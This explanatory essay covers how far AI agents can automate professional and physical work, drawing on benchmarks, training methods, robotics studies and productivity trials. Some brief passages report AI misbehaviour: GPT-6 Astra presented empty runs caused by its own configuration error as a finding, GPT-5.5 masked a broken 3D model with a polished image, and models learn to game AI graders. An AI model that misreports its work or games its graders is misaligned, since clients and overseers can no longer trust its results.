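The most detailed analysis of failures covers about 400 evaluations from 2025. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of cases, was incomplete in 35.7%, included corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and had files that were inconsistent with one another in 14.8%. One deliverable could have several of these faults. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Agents did best at making sound effects, logos, reports and simple interactive charts, separating vocals from music, and doing web research.

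By July 2026, the mistakes were often less obvious. Animations were smoother and matched the soundtrack better, and floor plans were more accurate, but the results still fell short of professional quality. Agents also still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game that runs in real time. An agent that sees a game mainly as a series of screenshots will struggle to tell whether the game plays well.

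Welingelichte Kringen writes that the hardest projects are still those with many files that must fit together, such as building drawings or a 3D model of a house, and that programming work often goes wrong too. But its account of what AI does well closely follows Scale's 2025 findings, so it may be a poor guide to which 141 projects Fable 5.2 failed in November.

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by the hours that professionals had spent on them, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. METR's time horizons, by contrast, rest on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center attributes its result to the index's mix of very different kinds of work. Digital art and coding can take a person hours and a model minutes, while a model may fail completely at a short transcription job.

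Brand and Burnham found that many of the hours in the ten public projects went into fiddly details. For example, a freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations. An agent that can write code to place and move objects may get through such details quickly. Its success then depends more on whether it can see when the result looks wrong.

Length could still matter within a single type of work, such as animation. The Center for AI Safety's finding also predates Fable 5.2 and rests on few successes, since GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects, a handful in each group. Even so, the finding means that Fable 5.2's 41.3% does not imply a time horizon of about 29 hours, the average length of an RLI project.

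### Why an automated judge overrated newer models

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge opened the agent's work and the freelancer's in the relevant programs and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used the judge to grade two newer models.

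The judge overstated both models' automation rates. It gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, 2.9 times the 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, 2.3 times the human evaluators' 8.33%. Even if the judge had accepted every GPT-5.5 project that the humans accepted, the humans would have rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted.

One of GPT-5.5's failures shows how this can happen. A client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive image of the bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a malformed shape with no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it to discover this.

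Using such programs is among current agents' weakest skills, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults as the AI worker. This mattered less with older models, because an empty file or a childlike drawing is easy to reject. As the work becomes more polished, the remaining faults are harder to find, and a threshold that suited the old failures becomes too lenient. The agent that criticises drafts may make the problem worse, since it encourages the worker to fix only the faults an AI reviewer notices.

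The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It may therefore be useful for comparing models, though not for estimating how much of their work a client could accept.

### How other work benchmarks compare

Other benchmarks cover different parts of the economy. Their scores vary widely, partly because they differ in where the tasks come from, how much irrelevant material surrounds them and who grades the work.

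OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks written by experienced professionals, and each takes a person about seven hours on average. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to parity with professionals, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons with their work, according to Clark in *Import AI 429*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. In the same period, the standard GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, though the two tests used different settings for how long it could reason.

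The difference in content explains much of this. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which usually produce documents and spreadsheets. A typical task is to use a price list and some public standards to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The system gets all the information it needs or can find it on the web. Most RLI projects produce visual or audio work, and language models have long been weaker at that.

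Later GDPval results often come from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis in which an AI judge compares the models with one another. CodingFleet lists scores of 1932 for Fable 5 and 1890 for Opus 4.8 in June 2026, as reported by Anthropic. On the usual Elo scale, a 42-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. GDPval-AA doesn't use the professionals' work, so these scores don't show whether either model is as good as a person.

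APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours on average. The agent works among duplicates, half-finished projects and files from unrelated clients. In one task, it has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains other countries' privacy laws. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of specific facts, which is easier than judging a design. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

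Brand and Burnham think this mess probably makes APEX-Agents more realistic. But its designers used language models to make the tasks harder, so 30% may understate how well agents would do on a typical banker's or lawyer's two-hour tasks. The software may also have held the models back. The agents had to manage 79 tools, many of which repackaged ordinary programming libraries that the models probably know better.

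Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley designed Agents' Last Exam with advice from more than 300 specialists to test agents on long professional tasks that require tools. GPT-5.5 led with 24.0% in June 2026 and Fable 5 came third with 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Fable 5 passed none of the tasks in the hardest tier, as Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reported. On the RLI a month later, Fable 5 did more than twice as well as GPT-5.5. The two tests therefore rank the two models in opposite order, and neither ranking will hold for every employer.

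EconEvals covers far more occupations with much simpler tasks. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) matched about 4.5 million public conversations between people and chatbots to the 2,087 work activities in a US government database. They found at least 50 suitable questions for 143 of the activities. To cover the rest, they had a language model play workers in each occupation and write requests those workers might make. Another model checked that the requests were realistic and answerable.

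An AI judge then compared the answers of ten models with those of an older one, OpenAI's o3-mini. The best of the ten was gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model from OpenAI, but the comparison left out some of the most expensive models. EconEvals estimates that its questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, against more than $500,000 for GDPval's, and acknowledges that GDPval's tasks are better. The models answer single requests without using tools or producing a finished product, and EconEvals doesn't compare them with people.

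| Test | Source of tasks | Setting | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Mostly past freelance projects | Only the files needed | People compare with a professional's work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Written by professionals | Only the files needed, plus the web | Experts compare blind with a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Written by professionals | Many irrelevant files, no web | AI checks a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
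| EconEvals | Chatbot conversations and AI-written requests | A single request | AI compares with o3-mini's answer | No human comparison |

Wan and colleagues also used simulated workers, and estimated that a chatbot could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. People made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Workers may be missing an opportunity, or the simulations may have overestimated the savings. The simulations point to some practical obstacles, chiefly confidential data and company systems that a chatbot can't reach.

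### Delegating tasks and automating professions

Brand and Burnham base their doubts about automating whole professions on the design of the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents. In all three tests, the agent gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result, without needing to know the company's policies or plans. They expect that if agents reach top scores, people will delegate more of the work itself and spend more time planning, giving instructions and checking results. Programmers who use coding agents already work this way.

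Epoch's tests of its own office work show the difference between helping with a task and taking it over. The best models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues say the models' work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a finding about the models, and someone who understood the experiment had to catch the mistake. Epoch has, however, partly automated making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try.

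Brand and Burnham's argument is weaker for freelancers than for employees. Someone who makes logos or short animations on Upwork sells complete projects, and if an agent can deliver them, the client may not need the freelancer. But the RLI also leaves out part of a freelancer's job. The freelancers supplied the briefs after they had finished the work, and the researchers went back to them for missing details. The agent therefore starts with complete instructions and doesn't have to find out what the client wants, as a freelancer often does.

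Delegation also requires someone to check the work. In 2025, evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, while the projects took a median of 11.5 hours to do. If clients could check work that quickly, they might find it worthwhile to try an agent first even if it failed more often than not. But the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare with, and most of the failures they saw were obvious. A client with a new project has no such version, and the faults in agents' work are becoming harder to see.

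## Why reasoning and coding came before ordinary competence

Many of the agents' freelance projects failed because of faults that most people would notice at once, such as a house that looks different in two drawings. Yet by 2025 the leading models were among the best competitive programmers in the world. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an earlier version of this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could already play checkers and take intelligence tests at an adult level, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was difficult or impossible.

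Moravec used evolution to explain why reasoning is easier for computers than seeing and moving. Animals have seen and moved for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain responsible. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it hard because their brains are poorly adapted to it, so that difficulty is a bad guide to how much computation it takes.

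### What differences between people reveal

In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, discussed a version of the argument based on how much ability varies among people. Erdil argued that if nearly everyone is about equally good at something, evolution has probably optimised it, so engineers have to match a highly refined system. If people differ enormously, most of them are far below what a brain could do, and a machine can overtake them easily.

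His example was chess. A middling club player has a rating of about 1200 and a world champion about 2800. Under the Elo rating system, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((2800 − 1200)/400)) = 1/10,001

so the club player would earn about one point in 10,000 games. Erdil estimated that chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude of growth in computing and better software to cross that range. Human brains don't differ 100,000-fold in size or energy use. He concluded that evolution never optimised people for chess, and that chance differences in genes, upbringing and culture make some people far better at it than others. Running is different, since a champion sprinter is perhaps twice as fast as an ordinary adult.

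Barnett gave assembling IKEA furniture as an example of a skill that varies little between people. Most adults can do it, and the quicker ones may just be more patient. He said people tend to admire rare skills and overlook the ones everybody has, although the economy depends mostly on the common ones. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages. Erdil accepted that technology needs mathematics, but said it is one input to a process with probably hundreds of other bottlenecks.

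Erdil called his rule a tendency and said it had counterexamples. Fluent language is an important one. Language models wrote fluent prose years before they could solve olympiad mathematics problems. By his rule, language should have been very hard for machines, because nearly all adults speak their native language fluently and the differences between them are small compared with those in chess.

Reading poses a different problem for the rule. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have optimised reading, but nearly everyone reads competently where schooling is universal. Small differences in ability between people can therefore come from universal practice. If every child played chess for several hours a day, the gap between ordinary players and champions would probably shrink a lot, but chess would be no harder for a computer.

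Sutskever raised a related objection in his interview with Patel. He agreed that evolution may have prepared people well for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming from much less data than models need, and evolution can't have prepared them for programming. He took this as a sign that people are better learners in general. If he is right, Moravec's explanation accounts for seeing and moving but not for the whole gap between people and machines.

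The rule also gives a reason to doubt that progress will be slow. In a skill where people differ little, nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching the ordinary level. A machine that reaches that level needs to improve only a little more to match the best people, so decades of failure could end quite suddenly.

### How models learn from checkable answers

Training methods offer another explanation for why reasoning came early, and one that fits the language example better. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can produce the scores. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The training then goes roughly like this:

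1. The model writes eight separate solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 47, and gives a score of 1 or 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in above-average solutions become slightly more likely, and the steps in the others slightly less likely.
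5. The model moves on to the next problem.

This is a simplified form of group relative policy optimisation, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. If r is a solution's score and r̄ is the group's average, the solution's "advantage" is

A = r − r̄

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right ones get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. A common mistake is to count the multiples of 15 twice, which gives 53. Solutions that subtract the duplicates score better, so the model learns to subtract them without anyone explaining the mistake. It can learn to check its work in the same way. Patel thought reasoning had turned out to be simpler than he expected, and that much of the gain came from phrases like "wait, let's go back".

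The model learns nothing from a problem when its eight solutions are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is zero. If it solves a problem with probability p, the scores have a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves, and harder ones as it improves.

Mathematics and programming are unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. A computer can check an answer or run a program's tests almost instantly. Developers can create new problems by changing the numbers in old ones, or by collecting past bugs from open-source software along with the tests that caught them. The internet also has a huge amount of text about both subjects, so a language model gets some answers right before reinforcement learning starts. If it succeeded only once in a million attempts, nearly every group of eight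 attempts would contain no success to reinforce.

That starting point took years to build. Besiroglu told Patel that building a reasoning model would have looked insurmountable in 2015, because developers would first have had to assemble tens of trillions of tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. AlphaZero learned chess without text, where even random play produces some wins to learn from. But Erdil said the same method didn't produce competent systems when people tried it on mathematics.

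Erdil also pointed out that many AI milestones since 1950, including chess and Go, were complex reasoning tasks, so the success of reasoning models should not have been a great surprise. Those games have clear winners and large differences in skill between human players, so they fit both explanations. Language helps distinguish the two because people differ little in fluency, yet machines learned it early, with plentiful training text and each next word as an answer to check against. This suggests that data and scoring matter at least as much as evolutionary history.

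### Jobs without a quick, clear score

An employee might look after a small company's largest customer. If she does well, the customer renews its contract at the end of the year.

No program can check whether an email struck the right tone. Developers can have a second model grade emails against written criteria, but then the trained model learns to write whatever the grader scores highly, even where the grader is wrong. This is a serious risk, because the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed two to three times as many projects as human judges did.

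The real result also takes too long to arrive. If a model spends five minutes on each mathematics problem, a single copy can make 288 scored attempts in a day. The contract produces one score a year, and training would have to spread that score over thousands of emails and calls, most of which made no difference. The customer may have renewed because a competitor raised its prices. The model also can't repeat the year seven more times with the same customer from the same starting point.

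Much of what the employee does leaves no record. She may notice a pause during a phone call, guess that the customer is unhappy and arrange a visit. If the training text rarely includes such moments, the model will seldom handle them well, and reinforcement learning will have little good behaviour to strengthen. Erdil told Patel that many human skills lack good training data.

Developers can build simulated companies in which the customers are also models and a year passes in minutes. A model can then make many attempts at little expense, but it learns what satisfies simulated customers. Whether that helps with real customers depends on how well the model generalises.

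Checkability therefore explains the 2025 gap better than any fixed ranking of easy and hard skills. It also makes the gap look less permanent, because developers can train on a task once they find a good way to score it. But researchers have named several abilities they think such training won't supply, and the systems of 2026 provide some evidence on each.

### Acting on what one knows

In early 2025 Anthropic had Claude play *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s Nintendo game, and it got stuck in Mount Moon, a cave near the beginning. Erdil told Patel the delay was 48 hours and told Barnett it was about 72. He found this interesting because Claude knew the game well from the many guides online. A player stuck in the same cave could have asked Claude for help and probably received decent advice, but Claude's own play didn't reflect that knowledge.

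Barnett had seen the same thing in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent at the time. It reread the same content repeatedly, or stopped at a page because it didn't know which button led to the next one. He thought a chatbot could have told him where to click.

The Pokémon example is now out of date. ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* reports Anthropic's own claim that Claude Fable 5 completed *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, using only raw screenshots. This required vision as well as action, since the model had to work out where it was from the picture. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 could rebuild a web application's code from screenshots and needed less supporting software for visual tasks than earlier Claude models.

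Fable 5 could still draw on all those online guides. Besiroglu had proposed a harder test to Patel, in which a model would download an arbitrary game released on the Steam online store after the model's training data ends, and play it to the end. Patel objected that AI had already shown long-term planning in the strategy game StarCraft. Erdil replied that a system built for one narrow environment is little evidence of a general skill, just as software that reacts to one kind of video feed is far from general control of a body.

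### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to Besiroglu's test. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions. The player must work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. For example, pressing an arrow might move a block, and the block might open a door if it is the right colour. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores poorly.

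People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out, the best AI scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and on 3 September the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the scaffold, which the foundation calls a harness. A long game produces more text and images than a model can usefully consider at once, and the harness determines which parts are kept, condensed or dropped. The 62.7% result comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. The 99.9% result comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The Next Web's report, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), makes this point in its title.

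The lower figure is the one to compare with Opus 5's 30.16%. The higher one is still informative, because customers can use a model with its developer's software. If better record-keeping raises the score by 37 points, much of Astra's difficulty on the Standard harness came from lacking a good way to track what it had already discovered, which is a much smaller defect than being unable to learn new rules.

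The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people in all areas). The games are short, wait for the player's move and have a definite end, so developers can build similar ones and train models on them with automatic scoring. A commercial game may last 40 hours and keep moving while the player thinks. In July 2026 agents still couldn't test a real-time game for a freelance client. Even so, models are no longer helpless in a game without a walkthrough.

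### Learning on the job

Patel's own doubts are mainly about continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience after training. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by replacing the student after each mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to a new student, who has never held a saxophone. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become.

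A model's weights normally stay fixed after its release, so it begins each new job with the same skills. It can adapt within a conversation, but most of that adaptation is lost when the conversation ends. Employees are often not very useful in their first weeks either, but they become valuable because they remember corrections, learn what their boss cares about and find small ways to work faster.

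The main remedy so far is better notes. According to ChatAI, Anthropic said that Fable 5 stayed effective over tasks involving millions of tokens and benefited considerably from notes and files it could consult later. This may be enough for many office jobs. A file can record that the finance director wants figures in thousands, or that one supplier always invoices late, and an agent that reads the file will handle both correctly.

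Notes work less well for skills that people can't easily put into words. An editor may need a year to learn which jokes suit a magazine, and would struggle to write down the rule. But this limitation may matter less for a model than for Patel's saxophonists, because each new student lacks the basic skill, while a new copy of Fable 5 can already write and program and needs only the local details.

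Of the abilities in dispute, continual learning has the least direct evidence on either side. Good evidence would come from following one agent through months in the same workplace and measuring whether it needs fewer corrections. ARC-AGI-3 covers only learning within a single game. The best models fail to meet Epoch's standard for an employee, but that isn't decisive either, because new employees also need time. Patel expects continual learning to have large effects when it arrives, because what one copy of a model learns could be passed on to all the others.

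### Generalising from few examples

Sutskever has a more basic doubt, about how much experience a model needs. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because that student evidently has a talent that carries over to other work. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, with even more practice, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate more and train the models on them all.

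Models train on far more data than people take in. A person who took in 50,000 words a day for 20 years would reach 365 million. The tens of trillions of tokens that Besiroglu mentioned are more than ten thousand times as many. Sutskever also noted that a teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice, though sight and a sense of movement presumably give the teenager a head start.

Recent models do carry skills over into fields nobody trained them for. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, staff and models tried to operate a robot dog, and Claude Opus 4.7 did many of the tasks by itself. Anthropic attributed this to general scaling, because it had made no concerted effort to improve the models' robotics skills. GPT-6 Astra's developers did not design it for the physical world either. But it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera,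 according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

These results weaken the claim that narrow training produces only narrow skills. They don't refute Sutskever's point about efficiency, because the models had already learned from far more text than anyone could read. But the amount of data a model needed in training doesn't matter to an employer if the model can then pick up a new task from a few examples, so inefficiency is a practical problem only where data is scarce.

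Housework is such a case. The Californian company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had not seen before, on tasks such as folding towels, making beds and tidying living rooms. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a version trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. Both versions had the same practice at the tasks elsewhere, so the extra data made the robots generalise much better. That is good news for developers who can pay to record people, but it is also what Sutskever would expect of a system that learns inefficiently. Figure ran the trials itself and says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

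### Carrying out long plans

Erdil told Barnett that AI lacked the ability to form plans, carry them out and adapt them when circumstances changed. He thought models had made some progress on this by 2025, but much less than in mathematics.

Software projects now offer evidence to the contrary. Anthropic says the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The result starts on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and file storage, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

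A simple calculation shows why such projects suit AI better than their length suggests. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If nothing catches its mistakes, the chance of a perfect result is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. Now suppose that an automatic test catches every mistake and the agent gets up to three tries at each step. If the tries are independent, a step fails for good only once in a million times, and the whole project succeeds 99.9% of the time. The agent is no better at any single step.

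Formal proofs have the most thorough tests, because a computer checks every line. Mediasat reports that Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem took 1,000 agents 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. In a two-month negotiation, by contrast, nobody can test the opening offer and take it back. The software results show that models can organise very large projects, but not that they can follow a long plan without frequent checks. Real tests are also less complete than those in this calculation, and repeated tries often fail for the same reason.

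### Sight, hands and robots

Moravec's paradox was first about physical skill, and in 2025 it still seemed to hold there. When Patel said that the models were almost there, Erdil replied that he couldn't ask Claude to pick up a cup. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola writes that many researchers thought language models could plan a robot's work but not fully control the robot, because they responded too slowly and had a poor grasp of space and of physical cause and effect. Isola thinks these limits are starting to disappear.

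How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how much of the movement it has to handle. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested several language models on a robotic arm, simulated two-legged and four-legged robots, and a real robot dog. The models mostly failed when they commanded the motors directly. They did much better when they told the robot where to go and left the balance and footwork to a controller that engineers had already trained.

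A study described by The Decoder found something similar when models wrote robot control code for seven handling tasks, from lifting a cube to work with two arms. The models failed without building blocks designed by people, but a scaffold with automatic debugging and reusable functions made up much of the difference. The researchers also used reinforcement learning with scores from a physics simulation. A simulator can detect whether the cube left the table and reset it for another try, which makes a physical skill checkable. Moravec's explanation alone gives no reason to expect this to help much.

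Precise movement remained hard for Claude Opus 4.7. With some practice, people in Project Fetch could steer the robot dog to gently nudge a beach ball back to its base. This requires noticing immediately when the ball drifts and correcting for it, which the model struggled to do. Anthropic said that language models were far from having solved robotics, and that its tasks had left out the hardest low-level control.

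Anthropic showed Claude Fable 5.2 controlling robots that solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture, and said its skills had improved even on robotics tasks it had never trained for. RoboDojo tests control of a simulated two-arm robot from camera images, and some trials change the lighting, background and clutter to test whether the model can still do the task. According to the announcement, which Zvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading general models that used the same scaffold, as well as most AI systems built specifically for robots. That result is good evidence against the view that physical skill needs an entirely different kind of AI. But it comes from a simulation, and Anthropic's videos don't show how often the robots fail.

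A commercial robot has to succeed far more often than one in a demonstration. Hindustan Times notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. A robot that packs 500 boxes a day and succeeds 99% of the time will spoil five of them. Epoch AI reviewed industrial, household and navigation tasks in 2026, considering speed and cost as well as reliability. It found that companies already use robots commercially to navigate, but most object handling is still at the research stage. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes at most, and that robots can't yet switch between tasks and learn new ones on the job as a worker can.

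In a study published in September 2026, Anthropic tried to estimate how much physical work today's robots could do. The study covered about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and used Claude for some of the ratings, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. Tasks were rated on a four-level scale, from those no robot can do to those robots can do in unpredictable places such as public streets.

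Robots could do about 74% of physical tasks, but El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that 49.8% of all physical tasks were possible only in places built for the machine, such as an assembly line. Only about a quarter were possible in less controlled settings. Physical work takes up 46% of American working hours, so the tasks robots could do make up about 34% of all work. Taxi drivers were the most exposed occupation, and most of the other highly exposed occupations also involve driving. Nurses were much less exposed because their work requires dexterity, touch and dealing with people.

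BMW's factory in South Carolina is an example of a purpose-built setting. During a ten-month pilot in 2025, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. BMW had to add safety barriers and partitions and improve the factory's 5G network, according to Market Business News.

For now, robots cost too much for nearly everything else. El Español reports that Anthropic found robots cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, while Dagens PS gives the same figure as a share of working time. Packing by hand is one of the few cases where a robot is cheaper, at $45,400 a year compared with $49,000 for a worker. Automating the work of welders, cleaners and dishwashers costs between 3.8 and almost six times as much as employing people. Cleaning robots are often slow and can do only part of the job, and a welding robot needs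 other machines for the work around the weld.

Equipment costs have historically fallen by about 3% a year. At that rate, the study estimates, robots would need 40 years to become competitive in just 10% of tasks. The arithmetic for a single job is similar. If wages stay the same, a robot that costs 3.8 times as much as a worker needs

ln 3.8 / −ln 0.97 ≈ 44 years

to reach the same cost. However, some robots are getting cheaper much faster than that. The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, Hindustan Times reports, a drop that would take about 42 years at 3% a year. Part of it may reflect a shift towards smaller models, and the robot itself is only part of the bill. Installation, supervision and changes to the building also cost money, and those costs depend on how well the robot copes with a place that nobody designed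 for it.

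## Why completing tasks is not the same as doing jobs

An employer who buys a robot that does half of a cleaner's work still has to pay someone for the other half. Office software has the same problem in Erdil's example of travel agents, since automating their bookings would leave most of the job to be done. But he gave Patel no figures for how travel agents spend their time, and when he said nobody has a job booking flights, Patel replied that some people do.

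Patel's stronger objection was that the rest of computer work consists of similar tasks. Erdil replied that the difficulty lies in putting them together. Suppose a storm cancels a family's flight. Their travel agent could send them through another city, but they would lose a nonrefundable hotel night, and the grandmother might not manage a six-hour wait. Each possible booking is easy to make, but choosing between them is hard and depends on knowing the family.

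Patel cited METR's time horizon as evidence that machines would learn this too. If the trend continued, AI systems would do month-long tasks by about 2030, and a month-long task includes fitting its parts together. This is a good argument for a long project with a fixed brief, but it is less convincing for a job where new requests keep arriving and someone has to decide which can wait.

### The bottleneck formula

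How much a worker gains from automating part of a job depends on how long the rest takes. If s is the share of working time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The unaffected part of the day still takes 1 − s, and the affected part shrinks to s/k. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

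Suppose AI can speed up tasks that take 40% of a worker's time. If it makes those tasks twice as fast, the worker's output rises by 25%. If it makes them ten times as fast, output rises by 56%, and if it makes them instant, 67%. Further speedups eventually add little because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before.

Someone usually also has to check the AI's work. If checking uses a fifth of the time saved, the worker saves 32% of the day instead of 40%, and output rises to 1/0.68 = 1.47 times its original level. The table applies the same rule to larger shares.

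| Share of working time that becomes instant | Output per worker, no checking | Output per worker, checking takes back a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 times | 1.47 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 100% | no limit | 5 times |

If nobody has to check the AI's work, automating the last tasks in a job raises output the most. Automating the first tenth of the job raises output by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. AI could therefore take over many tasks with little visible effect, then have a very large effect when it takes over the last few. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, output can never exceed five times its old level, even if AI does everything else. For a worker whose job is already 90% automated, eliminating the checking would raise output from 3.6 to 10 times its old level, while automating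 the remaining tenth would raise it only to 5 times.

The formula assumes that workers use the time they save to do more of the whole job. A travel agent with no additional customers finishes earlier instead. The formula also treats tasks as separable, but a lawyer who didn't write the first draft of a contract may need longer to check it because she knows it less well.

### Trials with experienced programmers

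The best evidence on these effects comes from software development, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI.

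In METR's (2025) trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to make them faster. METR considered their misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The trial covered only early-2025 tools and developers working on code they knew well, so it can't show how AI affects programmers now.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). AI may therefore have slowed either group slightly.

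By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and METR was paying them less, $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

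METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the full data.

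People report much larger gains when asked directly. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the first trial in mind. METR suspects the highest answers are exaggerated. But gains in value can differ from gains in speed, since a developer may use AI for useful work she would otherwise never have started.

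### From more code to finished software

A trial that times single tasks can't show whether more software reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers through its later stages. They used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's internal data on AI use. They matched each AI user with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many of the user's contemporaries were already using AI privately.

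Programmers save related changes together as a "commit". When a piece of work is ready, they open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. A "release" is a packaged version for users. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the developer, then agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with before AI |
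|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
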